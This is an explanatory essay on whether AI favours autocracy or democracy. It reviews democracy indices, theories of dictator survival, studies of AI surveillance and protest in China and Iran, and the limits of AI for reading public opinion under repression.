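# Great-Power Competition over AI and the Future of Authoritarian and Democratic Government

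## What would it mean for AI to favour autocracy or democracy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work that would otherwise take human intelligence. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both governments see that lead as a source of wealth and military strength. AI makes it cheaper for governments to watch, persuade and coerce the people they rule, but it also gives citizens new ways to inform themselves and organise. Scholars of politics have been asking whether these changes, and the rivalry between the two powers, will help authoritarian governments survive or help democracy survive and spread.

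An autocracy, or authoritarian government, is a regime whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which measures democracy with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, sorts regimes into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough free speech, free association or honest counting to make them fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law. Other researchers use an older scale called Polity. A weak democracy is a country that holds elections but falls below the usual cut-off for a mature democracy on such a scale. Democratisation is a change of regime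 towards free elections, civil liberties and accountable government. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media or civil liberties by an elected government.

### Where the world's regimes stand

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could put them on either side, so the true number of democracies might be anywhere from 74 to 95. The labels can mislead even for countries further from the line. V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy and did not list it among the uncertain cases, yet Hungarian voters had unseated a powerful incumbent by September 2026, according to *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026).

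Counting people instead of countries gives a darker picture. Nord and colleagues put 74 per cent of the world's population in autocracies and only 7 per cent in liberal democracies. India, which V-Dem calls an electoral autocracy, has more than a sixth of the world's people and makes up a good part of the 74 per cent.

Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties and grades them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It grades India Partly Free, but its totals show a decline, as V-Dem's do. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35 in 2025, the twentieth consecutive year in which declines outnumbered improvements. According to the accompanying press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 21 per cent of people live in Free countries,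 down from 46 per cent two decades earlier.

The two AI powers are far apart on both scales, though the gap has narrowed. V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy, and Freedom House scores it 9 out of 100. Freedom House still rates the United States Free, with a score of 81, but that score has fallen by 12 points since 2005, including 3 in 2025. V-Dem judges the United States more harshly. Nord and colleagues downgraded it from liberal to electoral democracy, a status it had not had for over 50 years. They cite the concentration of power in the presidency and a one-year drop of a third in the legislature's score as a check on the executive. They also note that the United States is close enough to the boundary that it might still be a liberal democracy, and they found its elections largely unaffected so far.

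None of these figures measures the effect of AI. AI may have made the long decline worse, but it did not start it, since the decline began in the mid-2000s and the machine learning breakthroughs behind today's AI date from 2012 onwards. Freedom House attributes the largest losses to armed conflict, coups, the erosion of democratic institutions and crackdowns by authoritarian leaders. The biggest fall of 2025 was in Guinea-Bissau, where armed men stormed the election commission's office and destroyed ballots.

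Feldstein and Joshi track digital repression, which is the use of digital tools to watch, censor, manipulate or punish a population for political ends. They report that the average country's score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they call AI a big factor in the rise. Their data cover internet shutdowns and ordinary censorship as well as surveillance and disinformation, so the increase alone doesn't show how much of it AI caused.

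### Three questions that often run together

Someone who says that AI "favours autocracy" may mean that existing autocracies will last longer, that democracies will decay, or that autocratic states will gain power relative to democratic ones. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The lifespan of autocracies depends on what political scientists call authoritarian resilience, a regime's ability to survive shocks such as protest, economic crisis, splits in the elite and succession. By one measure, this resilience has grown: the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since then, according to figures from Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported by Democracy Digest. Digital tools began to spread at about the same time, but the mix of autocracies also changed. *The Rising Threat of Revolt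 in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, reports that military regimes made up 38 per cent of all autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and less than 10 per cent by the early 2010s. Military regimes normally change leaders through coups, so their decline would probably have made autocracies last longer even without digital tools.

Democratic decay has mostly struck countries that were only half democratic. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next twenty years, and 71 per cent of the Not Free countries also kept their grade. But of the 59 Partly Free countries, 19 dropped to Not Free and 9 rose to Free. If a modest push from technology can tip a country in either direction, it is most likely to do so in Partly Free countries. Established democracies are also at risk. On V-Dem's finer scale, the number of liberal democracies fell from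 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. Freedom House's three grades largely miss this loss because many of these countries slipped only one class on V-Dem's scale.

Power between states is a separate question. Nord and colleagues compute a world average of liberal democracy, weighted by the size of each country's economy, and it has fallen by more than 36 per cent from its peak in 2000. This average can fall because an autocracy's economy grows faster than the rest or because a rich democracy becomes less democratic. The sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 came from democratic decline in the United States, so it isn't evidence that autocracies are catching up.

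The answers to the three questions could easily conflict. A ruler who uses AI to crush every independent organisation may stay in office longer but leave his country poorer and weaker abroad. A democratic government could win the race for AI and then use the power it gained against its own country's courts and press. "Favours" also implies a comparison with what would have happened without AI. An autocracy that survives ten more years with AI surveillance might have survived them anyway with informers and card files.

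### How autocracies survive, and how they fall

Rulers who do not have to win fair elections still have to keep people obedient. They can punish and frighten opponents (repression), buy support with jobs, contracts and money, or convince people that they deserve to rule (legitimacy).

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* models a dictator whose citizens cannot see directly whether he is competent. They judge him by their own living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media, and they overthrow him if they conclude that he is incompetent. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, the police or buying the elite's silence, but this leaves less for living standards. Censorship and buying off the elite are substitutes, since either keeps bad news from the public, and both make propaganda work better. An incompetent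 dictator can survive this way as long as economic shocks are not too large. A technology that made propaganda or censorship cheaper would therefore help him control what citizens learn and leave him more money for living standards.

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), distinguishes two threats to a dictator, one from the masses and the other from the allies with whom he has to share power, such as generals and party leaders. Svolik gathered data on the 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. Of the 303 whose manner of fall was clear, regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention ended the rule of 16.

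The count leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost elections or handed over power by the rules. It also treats any removal by insiders as a "coup", so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is included along with military takeovers. The two threats also overlap, even though they are counted separately. Svolik's own example of a popular uprising is Romania in 1989, where Nicolae Ceaușescu fell after protests spread across the country, and the protesters succeeded because the army refused to go on using force against them.

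A regime can also survive its leader's fall, as the Communist Party showed by ruling the Soviet Union for decades after Khrushchev. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that researchers who treat a change of leader as a change of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. They also found that researchers who count only transitions to democracy overestimate the survival of autocratic regimes by 100 per cent, since many autocracies give way to another autocracy.

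The way autocrats lose power has changed since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and calculated shares of all exits from office, so their percentages are lower than his. Military coups accounted for almost half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s and for less than 10 per cent in the decade before 2012, while the share of autocrats who left amid revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent. Democracy followed 45 per cent of the revolts that toppled a leader, but only 10 per cent of successful coups. A tool that prevents revolts would therefore block the route most likely to end in democracy, but do little about the insiders who have historically been the greater danger to dictators. A tool for watching generals would mainly protect against coups, so it might keep one man in office for longer without changing much for the public.

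### What a ruler cannot see

A dictator knows that frightened people will praise him. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of a 1998 book, the economist Ronald Wintrobe observed that a dictator cannot use force or even vast sums of money to find out whether his subjects truly support him. The dilemma is that the more he represses people, the less honest information he gets about what they think. Wintrobe (2001) argued that because this leaves a dictator permanently insecure, repression alone is not enough to keep him in power.

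Citizens' silence is a form of preference falsification, which means saying in public what is safe rather than what one believes. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government hide their wish for change as long as the opposition looks weak, and their silence keeps the opposition looking weak.

A made-up group of ten people shows how suddenly this can end. All ten dislike the government. One will protest whatever the others do. Two will join once they see two people in the street, a fourth person needs to see three, a fifth needs four, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. Only one person protests, and the government looks secure. But if one of the two who were waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one, that person joins. There are now two protesters,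 so the next person joins, and this continues until all ten are in the street, though hardly anyone's opinion has changed. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had hidden their hostility so well that they misled one another about the chances of an uprising and made governments they privately despised seem invincible.

Hidden discontent endangers a ruler, but it also protects him, because his opponents cannot see their own strength either. Scott Gehlbach and colleagues formally model the ruler's uncertainty about discontent in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025). More security forces help him stop unrest early, but they also produce more false displays of loyalty, which make it harder to know when to deploy the forces. In a sufficiently repressive state, he must either mobilise against a threat that may not exist or hold back when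 the danger may be real. AI that could infer private opinion from messages, purchases and movements would reduce this uncertainty, unless people learned to falsify those as well.

### Six factors without a sum

*AI Governance*, a research agenda Allan Dafoe wrote at the University of Oxford (2018), lists six factors that AI might change and that seem especially important to how liberal and democratic a government is: who controls wealth, and what technologies exist for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action.

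Dafoe expected the first four to favour mainly those who already hold power. AI would raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital, who are fewer than the people who work for a living, and would favour a few giant firms. Surveillance systems could soon reveal a person's behaviour, intentions and social network from everyday digital traces, which would at first strengthen whoever can use that information, most plausibly governments. Autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of soldiers, which Ceaușescu lost. Persuasion that works cheaply on millions of people at once could also shift power to states.

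Dafoe allowed for exceptions even here. Some cryptographic methods let an investigator search data for signs of crime without reading the rest, and people can also use surveillance to hold officials to account. Filters that choose what people read could isolate them in political bubbles, or steer them away from unreliable news and towards counter-arguments.

The last two factors favour citizens. A personal AI adviser could help someone take part in politics with better information and less effort. Dafoe thought this might need close to human-level AI and so arrive late, but ChatGPT gave the public a rough version only four years later. Tools for collective action could bring together people who share a neglected political position. They could also handle conditional promises, such as an American voter's agreement to back a third-party candidate if 40 per cent of the electorate agreed to do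 the same.

Four factors on one side and two on the other do not settle whether AI favours autocracy or democracy, because the list does not give the size of each effect. Nobody has a common unit for comparing a better-informed voter with a better-armed police force. The factors also affect one another. Software that searches social media for potential allies can also search it for potential ringleaders, so a tool's value for organising depends on how much surveillance there is. Much also depends on the existing political system. Courts in a liberal democracy can forbid the police to use face recognition, a check that closed autocracies lack. All six factors concern politics within a country, so they do not show how AI affects the balance of power between countries.

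*Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, draws the stronger conclusion that asking whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy overall "misses the point". That goes a little too far. Researchers can study whether one tool increased or reduced protest in one kind of regime, but they lack a sound way to combine such findings into an overall answer.

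The history of the internet shows how hard it is to predict which form of government a technology will favour. In the early 2000s optimists called the internet a "liberation technology" that would empower citizens under authoritarian rule. The Arab Spring of 2011, when protesters organised through social media and several long-serving dictators fell, seemed to prove them right. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote afterwards that social media had "almost certainly fueled a rise in revolts", although they noted that dictators could use it to track their opponents. Most of the hoped-for transitions to democracy then failed, and governments learned to censor and monitor the new networks. By 2020 Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright were describing autocracies that used the internet, social media and AI to hold off mass protest. The optimists had generalised from the first people to use the internet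 successfully and had not allowed for rulers learning to use it too. Many of today's pessimistic forecasts about AI rely just as heavily on one early adopter, China, and make little allowance for how citizens might adapt.

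## Does AI surveillance suppress protest?

Much of the evidence on AI and protest comes from China, as do many of the forecasts. China's finance ministry keeps a database of government purchases, so researchers can see which police forces bought face recognition and when, and compare those purchases with records of unrest.

### From camera to arrest

Face recognition is of little use to the police without a file of known faces. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes the file that Chinese police built under the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance programme that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Local police hold a database of residents' photographs, identity numbers, addresses and households, linked to similar databases across the country. A second database lists people who might threaten social stability or the regime. Police track these people through scanners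 in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a petitioner on the list (someone who takes complaints to higher officials) buys a ticket to Beijing, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

The project's second phase added street cameras and, later, face recognition. The software finds the faces in a video frame, turns each one into a list of numbers that describes its features, and compares that list with those computed from photographs on file. If the similarity passes a threshold the operator has set, an officer gets an alert with a name, a place and a time. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) reports that one such system, Skynet, a countrywide network that recognises vehicles and pedestrians, has 20 million cameras. It quotes a 2017 article that compared 50,000 of these cameras to 50,000 police officers who never sleep.

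The researcher Han Zhang argues, however, that information alone does not prevent protest, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Local police and "grid workers", who each watch a small neighbourhood, have to act on it, and governments used to have few ways to check whether they did. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about China's surveillance state, thinks the regime's control depends more on this human network than on face recognition.

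Police can use AI surveillance to identify and detain participants and organisers, or to deter people who expect to be identified. Kuran's chain reaction, in which each person joins a protest only after seeing enough others do so, helps explain why either might work. If the police detain the one person in a group of ten who would protest even alone, nobody else joins. If fear of the cameras makes the next person wait for two protesters instead of one, the first protester stays alone. Once all ten are in the street, however, the police have to deal with them all at once.

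AI surveillance can identify even people who protest alone. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin in 2019 after he had demonstrated alone. The European Court of Human Rights, which Russia no longer recognised, ruled in his favour in 2023, holding that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy.

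### Unrest, weather and police contracts

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of AI surveillance on protest. Its record of unrest comes from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. The paper uses 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, grouped into protests, demands (for a change of policy, for instance) and threats (such as a threat to boycott). It also identifies 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies signed with face-recognition companies, out of 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Most of the analysis compares prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

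They first asked whether police buy AI in response to unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures vary, was followed in the next quarter by about 0.20 standard deviations more procurement. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events a quarter, while the average was 2.4, so a small share of places and quarters must account for most of the events. Procurement was only slightly higher just before unrest and rose most in the quarter right after it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and a year after buying AI they hired fewer new officers and gave a larger share of the new hires desk jobs.

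But a booming city might have both more protests and police with more money to spend, without one causing the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, an outside shock that would change the amount of unrest but have no other connection with police purchases, and chose the weather. Storms can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out to protest. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with one another and with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day.

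When they used only the unrest that this model predicted, the estimated effect on procurement rose from 0.20 to 0.38. The larger estimate depends on how the method randomly splits the data, and the median over 100 different splits was 0.24. The predicted unrest also doesn't reflect weather alone, since weather strongly predicts local unrest only when the model also includes unrest elsewhere.

It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. A simple before-and-after comparison fails because police buy AI where they expect trouble, and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next. Prefectures with the most AI could therefore have the most protests even if the AI worked well. The comparison could also overstate the AI's effect, because unrest often dies down after a peak, and if police bought AI at the peak, the decline could be wrongly attributed to it.

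Beraja and colleagues got round this by asking whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places where the police already had a large stock of AI. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (AI stock × weather) + other factors

The AI stock is the number of police contracts up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest the weather model predicts. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country in the same quarter. The estimated *b* was 0.92, so in a prefecture with an average AI stock, one standard deviation more protest-friendly weather went with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. The estimated *c* was −0.23, so where the AI stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather went with only 0.69 standard deviations more unrest,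 or about 25% less. Replacing the AI stock with a combined measure of AI and cameras increased this reduction to more than half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate measures how unrest responds to weather, so it does not show that face recognition prevents a quarter of China's protests. In average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others (a difference of 0.008 standard deviations). Prefectures with large stocks of both AI and cameras had more unrest in average weather, probably because police in places with more unrest buy more of both.

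The estimate is also imprecise. The baseline result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, narrowly missing the 5 per cent level that researchers usually require. The margin of error runs from practically no effect to a cut of about half. When Beraja and colleagues allowed for differences in population, the estimated cut grew to 29 per cent and was significant at the 5 per cent level.

Their placebo tests are more reassuring. If prefectures with a lot of police AI were just better governed or keener on technology, AI in hospitals, schools and public banks should also go with less unrest. The estimate for such AI was a fifth as large and not clearly different from zero, though the police estimate is so uncertain that chance may explain part of the gap. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' prospects of promotion changed how people responded to the weather, and controlling for recent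 police hiring barely changed the result. But the police had not bought AI at random, and none of these tests covers the informers and neighbourhood watchers whom Pei considers so important. Beraja and colleagues wrote that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of AI on later unrest, as quoted in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

The data also have weaknesses. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. News reports can also miss events that the authorities censor. Beraja and colleagues reply that China generally lets the media report local unrest, that their counts resemble those of Radio Free Asia, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike. This answers the concern about simple censorship fairly well, but if face recognition helped police keep protests too small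 for journalists to notice, the number of reports would fall by more than the number of protests. The measure of AI is also rough, because it counts contracts with face-recognition companies, some of which mainly make hardware.

The study ends in 2020, before large language models such as those behind ChatGPT came into wide use, so it covers facial recognition software but not software that can read millions of private messages. Beraja and colleagues also found that the contracts led the companies that won them to innovate more. They conclude that AI provides one part of the state's coercive power, and do not claim that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

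*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, reached a similar result with different protest data. It uses records of 136,330 protests in China and a map of cameras that software compiled from 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. This is a correlation, and those cities may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. But police buy more AI after unrest, which on its own would mean more protests in cities with more AI, so the finding supports *AI-tocracy*.

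### Fear or arrest?

The street-view study also helps distinguish two ways surveillance could suppress protest, by deterring people and by helping police identify them. Cameras are visible, so if fear alone kept people at home, cities with more cameras should have fewer protests. But the number of cameras had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, and there were signs that some had moved 200 to 400 metres away. Face recognition, which lets police find organisers before a protest grows, was associated with the larger declines.

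Fear of surveillance still discourages some participation. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu reported a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation because students feared that the state would single them out. Digital surveillance seemed less likely than in-person surveillance to damage people's trust in one another or their view of the regime, so it carries less political risk for the regime. However, the experiment did not test whether students would join a real protest. The effect may also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people more obedient in everyday life, but less so over time as they get used to it and reassess the risks.

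### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu's main study, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, suggests that surveillance can reduce public spending as well as protest, even though it could in principle help a government learn what citizens want and provide it. A dictator who can't tell determined opponents from people with milder complaints has to keep the second group content by spending on welfare and public services for everyone. Winning over determined opponents costs much more than jailing them. Once surveillance lets the police find them, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

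Xu tested this using the gradual construction of the Golden Shield Project. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and roughly 280 finished later. Xu compared changes in county spending between the two groups. Counties with finished systems increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 per cent more than the others. Two other methods gave estimates of 3.6 and 6.9 per cent. Welfare and farm spending still rose in these counties, but by about 31 million and 10 million yuan less per county than elsewhere. Education spending showed no clear difference.

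For the second phase, the government chose about 660 pilot counties, whose camera systems came into use in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu used a US congressional commission's database of political detentions, which had 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties, when the average was only 0.13. The increase remained after Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

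The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on welfare. Past arrests did not predict which counties the government chose as pilots, and arrests in the two groups had followed almost the same path before the last and largest wave of cameras. The spending figures cover only two years after the first phase was complete. Xu also identified the early finishers from the ministry's awards for excellent work, and police forces that won awards may also have been good at getting money. For the second phase, the signs of lower public spending include smaller grain and cotton harvests, which depend on much besides the government. The numbers of welfare centres and pupils did not change.

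Neither part of the study measures protest, and much of the technology was simpler than today's AI. The first phase consisted mainly of databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. The study does show what police do with better information. The rise in arrests fits better with police identifying more people to detain than with deterrence alone, since people too frightened to act give the police less reason to detain them. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to avoid surveillance, but could not test either explanation.

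### Beyond China

China is a closed autocracy with a large and well-funded police force, so its experience may not carry over to weaker states or to autocracies that hold multiparty elections. Xu argues that the theory does apply to autocracies with multiparty elections, and gives the example of Venezuela. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and gave officials the list in a simple computer program. The earnings of people on the list later fell by 5 per cent. This suggests that a government with a good enough list can single out its opponents without AI.

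Comparisons across many countries don't separate AI from other tools of digital repression. Wright and his co-authors (2020) found that digital repression as a whole lowers the risk of protest in dictatorships. The scores that Feldstein and Joshi published for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also measure digital repression as a whole. Between 2021 and 2025 the average score rose, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. Digital repression intensified in autocracies such as China, Russia and Myanmar, and rose from a low level in the United States, Argentina and Italy.

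A government could raise its score by switching off the internet, without using any AI. The scores also lack a comparison group of similar countries that did not adopt AI. They cannot show whether repression worked, because they measure what governments do and not how citizens respond. During the same years, protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh forced their leaders from office.

### When the crowds came anyway

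In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest the government's strict COVID-19 lockdowns. Police in those cities had access to the systems that Xu and Beraja studied. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance designed to identify individuals struggled with a mass response to a shared frustration. On 7 December the government announced that it was sweepingly relaxing the rules, though economic strain had also pushed it to do so. The authorities then detained some of the protesters.

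These protests don't contradict the findings of *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al.), which studied local unrest and excluded the few national events. Police may be able to end a dispute over wages or land by finding its organisers. But when a grievance affects everyone, people in many cities can come out without organisers, and there may be too many of them to arrest. A fall in local protests is therefore weak evidence that a regime is safer from a national uprising.

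Iran had such an uprising. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the Islamic dress code. Its crackdown on the protests had already killed hundreds, according to *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026). Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women kept defying the dress code in public despite the cameras. In late December 2025, a currency collapse set off new protests in Tehran, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran protest deaths seen rising with one estimate topping 20,000*. By January, millions of people had joined demonstrations across all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution.

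The Iranian state stopped the protests by killing people. Amnesty International's *Right to Protest* reports that security forces massacred protesters, mainly on 8 and 9 January, during the deadliest period of repression the organisation has recorded in decades of research on Iran. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children. The mission also found that the crackdown included crimes against humanity and that the authorities had arbitrarily detained tens of thousands of people.

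Nobody has established the full death toll, partly because the government cut off the internet. On 21 January the authorities put it at 3,117. Iran Human Rights had documented at least 3,428 killings and believed the true number was much higher (*Iran Protests Death Toll*, 2026). A British government briefing, *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091. It also gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January. Salari (2026), in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, reports some estimates above 30,000. Even the government's figure is several times the number killed in 2022.

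Iran had AI cameras in its streets and still faced an uprising that it could put down only with guns. But this is a poor test of face recognition against organisers, because the dress-code cameras were there to find women with uncovered hair. No one knows how many more people might have protested without them. The British briefing also records 42,324 arrests by 28 January but does not record how the police found those people, so AI may have helped the state punish protesters afterwards more than it kept them at home.

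## Can AI tell a ruler what the population really thinks?

Cameras can show the police who came to a protest. To prevent the next one, a ruler has to know how angry people are before they act. But people who fear punishment hide their anger, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. If AI could work out people's real opinions from what they write, buy and do, a ruler could repress them and still know what they thought.

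### One database for a billion people

The best-known argument that AI will help dictators in this way comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). In his account, democracies process information and make decisions through many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. In the twentieth century nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States and fell behind economically.

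The concentration of information was once the main handicap of authoritarian regimes, but machine learning could make it "their decisive advantage" because it works better with more data. A government that puts everything about a billion people into one database will get better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial information on a million.

Harari gives the example of a dictatorship that makes DNA sequencing compulsory and collects everyone's medical records, which would put it far ahead in medical research. He also imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that measure blood pressure and brain activity, so that the police could detect anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un.

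The medical example is the more convincing of the two. More records do mean better medicine, because people cannot change their DNA to please the government. They can, however, change what they say and write. The bracelet is meant to get around this by measuring the body, but a loyal citizen who is terrified of failing the test might also have high blood pressure.

### Bad data from officials

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that AI would repeat autocrats' own distortions back to them. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Henry Farrell explains that when a figure affects officials' careers, they manipulate it, and an algorithm that learns from the figure will reproduce the manipulation. Machine learning can also make biases worse. Suppose a model learns from past arrests that one district is disloyal.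 The police send more officers there and make more arrests, which then seem to confirm the prediction. In a democracy, journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose such a mistake, but an autocracy has far fewer people who can safely do so.

Farrell admits that the 2022 essay made "plausibility claims" and did not test them. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar argument and point out that officials can distort the data. Local authorities may hide incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats to look busy when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reason to overstate its reliability. Leaders may trust the resulting numbers more than an official's word because a computer produced them.

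The economist David Yang takes a more favourable view of China's abilities. *China: Autocracy 2.0* (2024) contrasts older dictatorships, which ruled by coercion and knew little about their people, with today's China, which uses an advanced bureaucracy and technology to manage information and officials' incentives. For instance, a central government can compare a county's economic reports with satellite images or electricity use, which local officials find harder to falsify. AI makes such checks easier, but it would help less with opinions, which can't be observed directly.

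Even imperfect AI would be useful to a ruler if it gauged public opinion better than existing methods do. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments already run secret opinion polls and petition systems because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public know it too.

### An experiment with censored posts

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether repression spoils the data that AI needs. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and used a real model from a Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive each post was. This let him approximate the machine learning that Chinese censors use and examine how the data affected its performance.

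The AI became less accurate at censorship as past censorship and repression increased. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy fell further in times of crisis, "when people reveal their true preferences". A model learns what dissent looks like from the posts people dared to write. In a crisis, when the government most needs the model, people start to write things they had kept to themselves, and the model has few similar examples to learn from.

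Yang then tried to improve the model. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, since the new posts had the same gaps as the old ones. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) conclude more broadly that data from democracies can make AI more useful for repression elsewhere.

Foreign data only partly corrects the bias in domestic data. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, points out that people inside China write about politics in homophones, puns and euphemisms that rarely appear on Western platforms. He also cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that they don't give the censors examples of coded language.

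Yang's experiment tested how well AI can censor posts, not how well it can measure public opinion, but software that fails to recognise a new complaint will also fail to count it. The result suggests that AI will be least informative in the most repressive states and more useful to autocracies that tolerate some criticism. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how the Chinese state leaves the internet open enough to learn from it while preventing people from using it to free themselves. Tolerating more complaints gives the state better data but also makes it easier for unhappy people to find one another.

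### A hundred opponents among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a different problem, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the police act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people (false positives). Raising it to spare the innocent means missing more real opponents (false negatives). They argue that no system can avoid this tradeoff.

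The difficulty is greatest when the base rate, the share of people who have the trait the police are looking for, is very low. Take a city of 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real opponents of the regime, and a screen that is 99 per cent accurate for opponents and innocents alike. It flags 99 of the 100 opponents. But it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 innocents, or 9,999 people. The share of flagged people who are real opponents is:

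opponents flagged / (opponents flagged + innocents flagged) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

About 99% of the people on the police list have therefore done nothing. Acting on the whole list would anger thousands of families and teach the public that obedience does not protect them, while ignoring it would waste the money spent on the system.

Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because the arithmetic depends on the error rate, and better technology can lower it. A screen that wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of innocents would produce about 100 false alarms. The police could also run a second screen on the people whom the first one flagged:

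| Method | Opponents flagged | Innocents flagged | Share who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two screens with independent errors | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three screens with independent errors | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two screens, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

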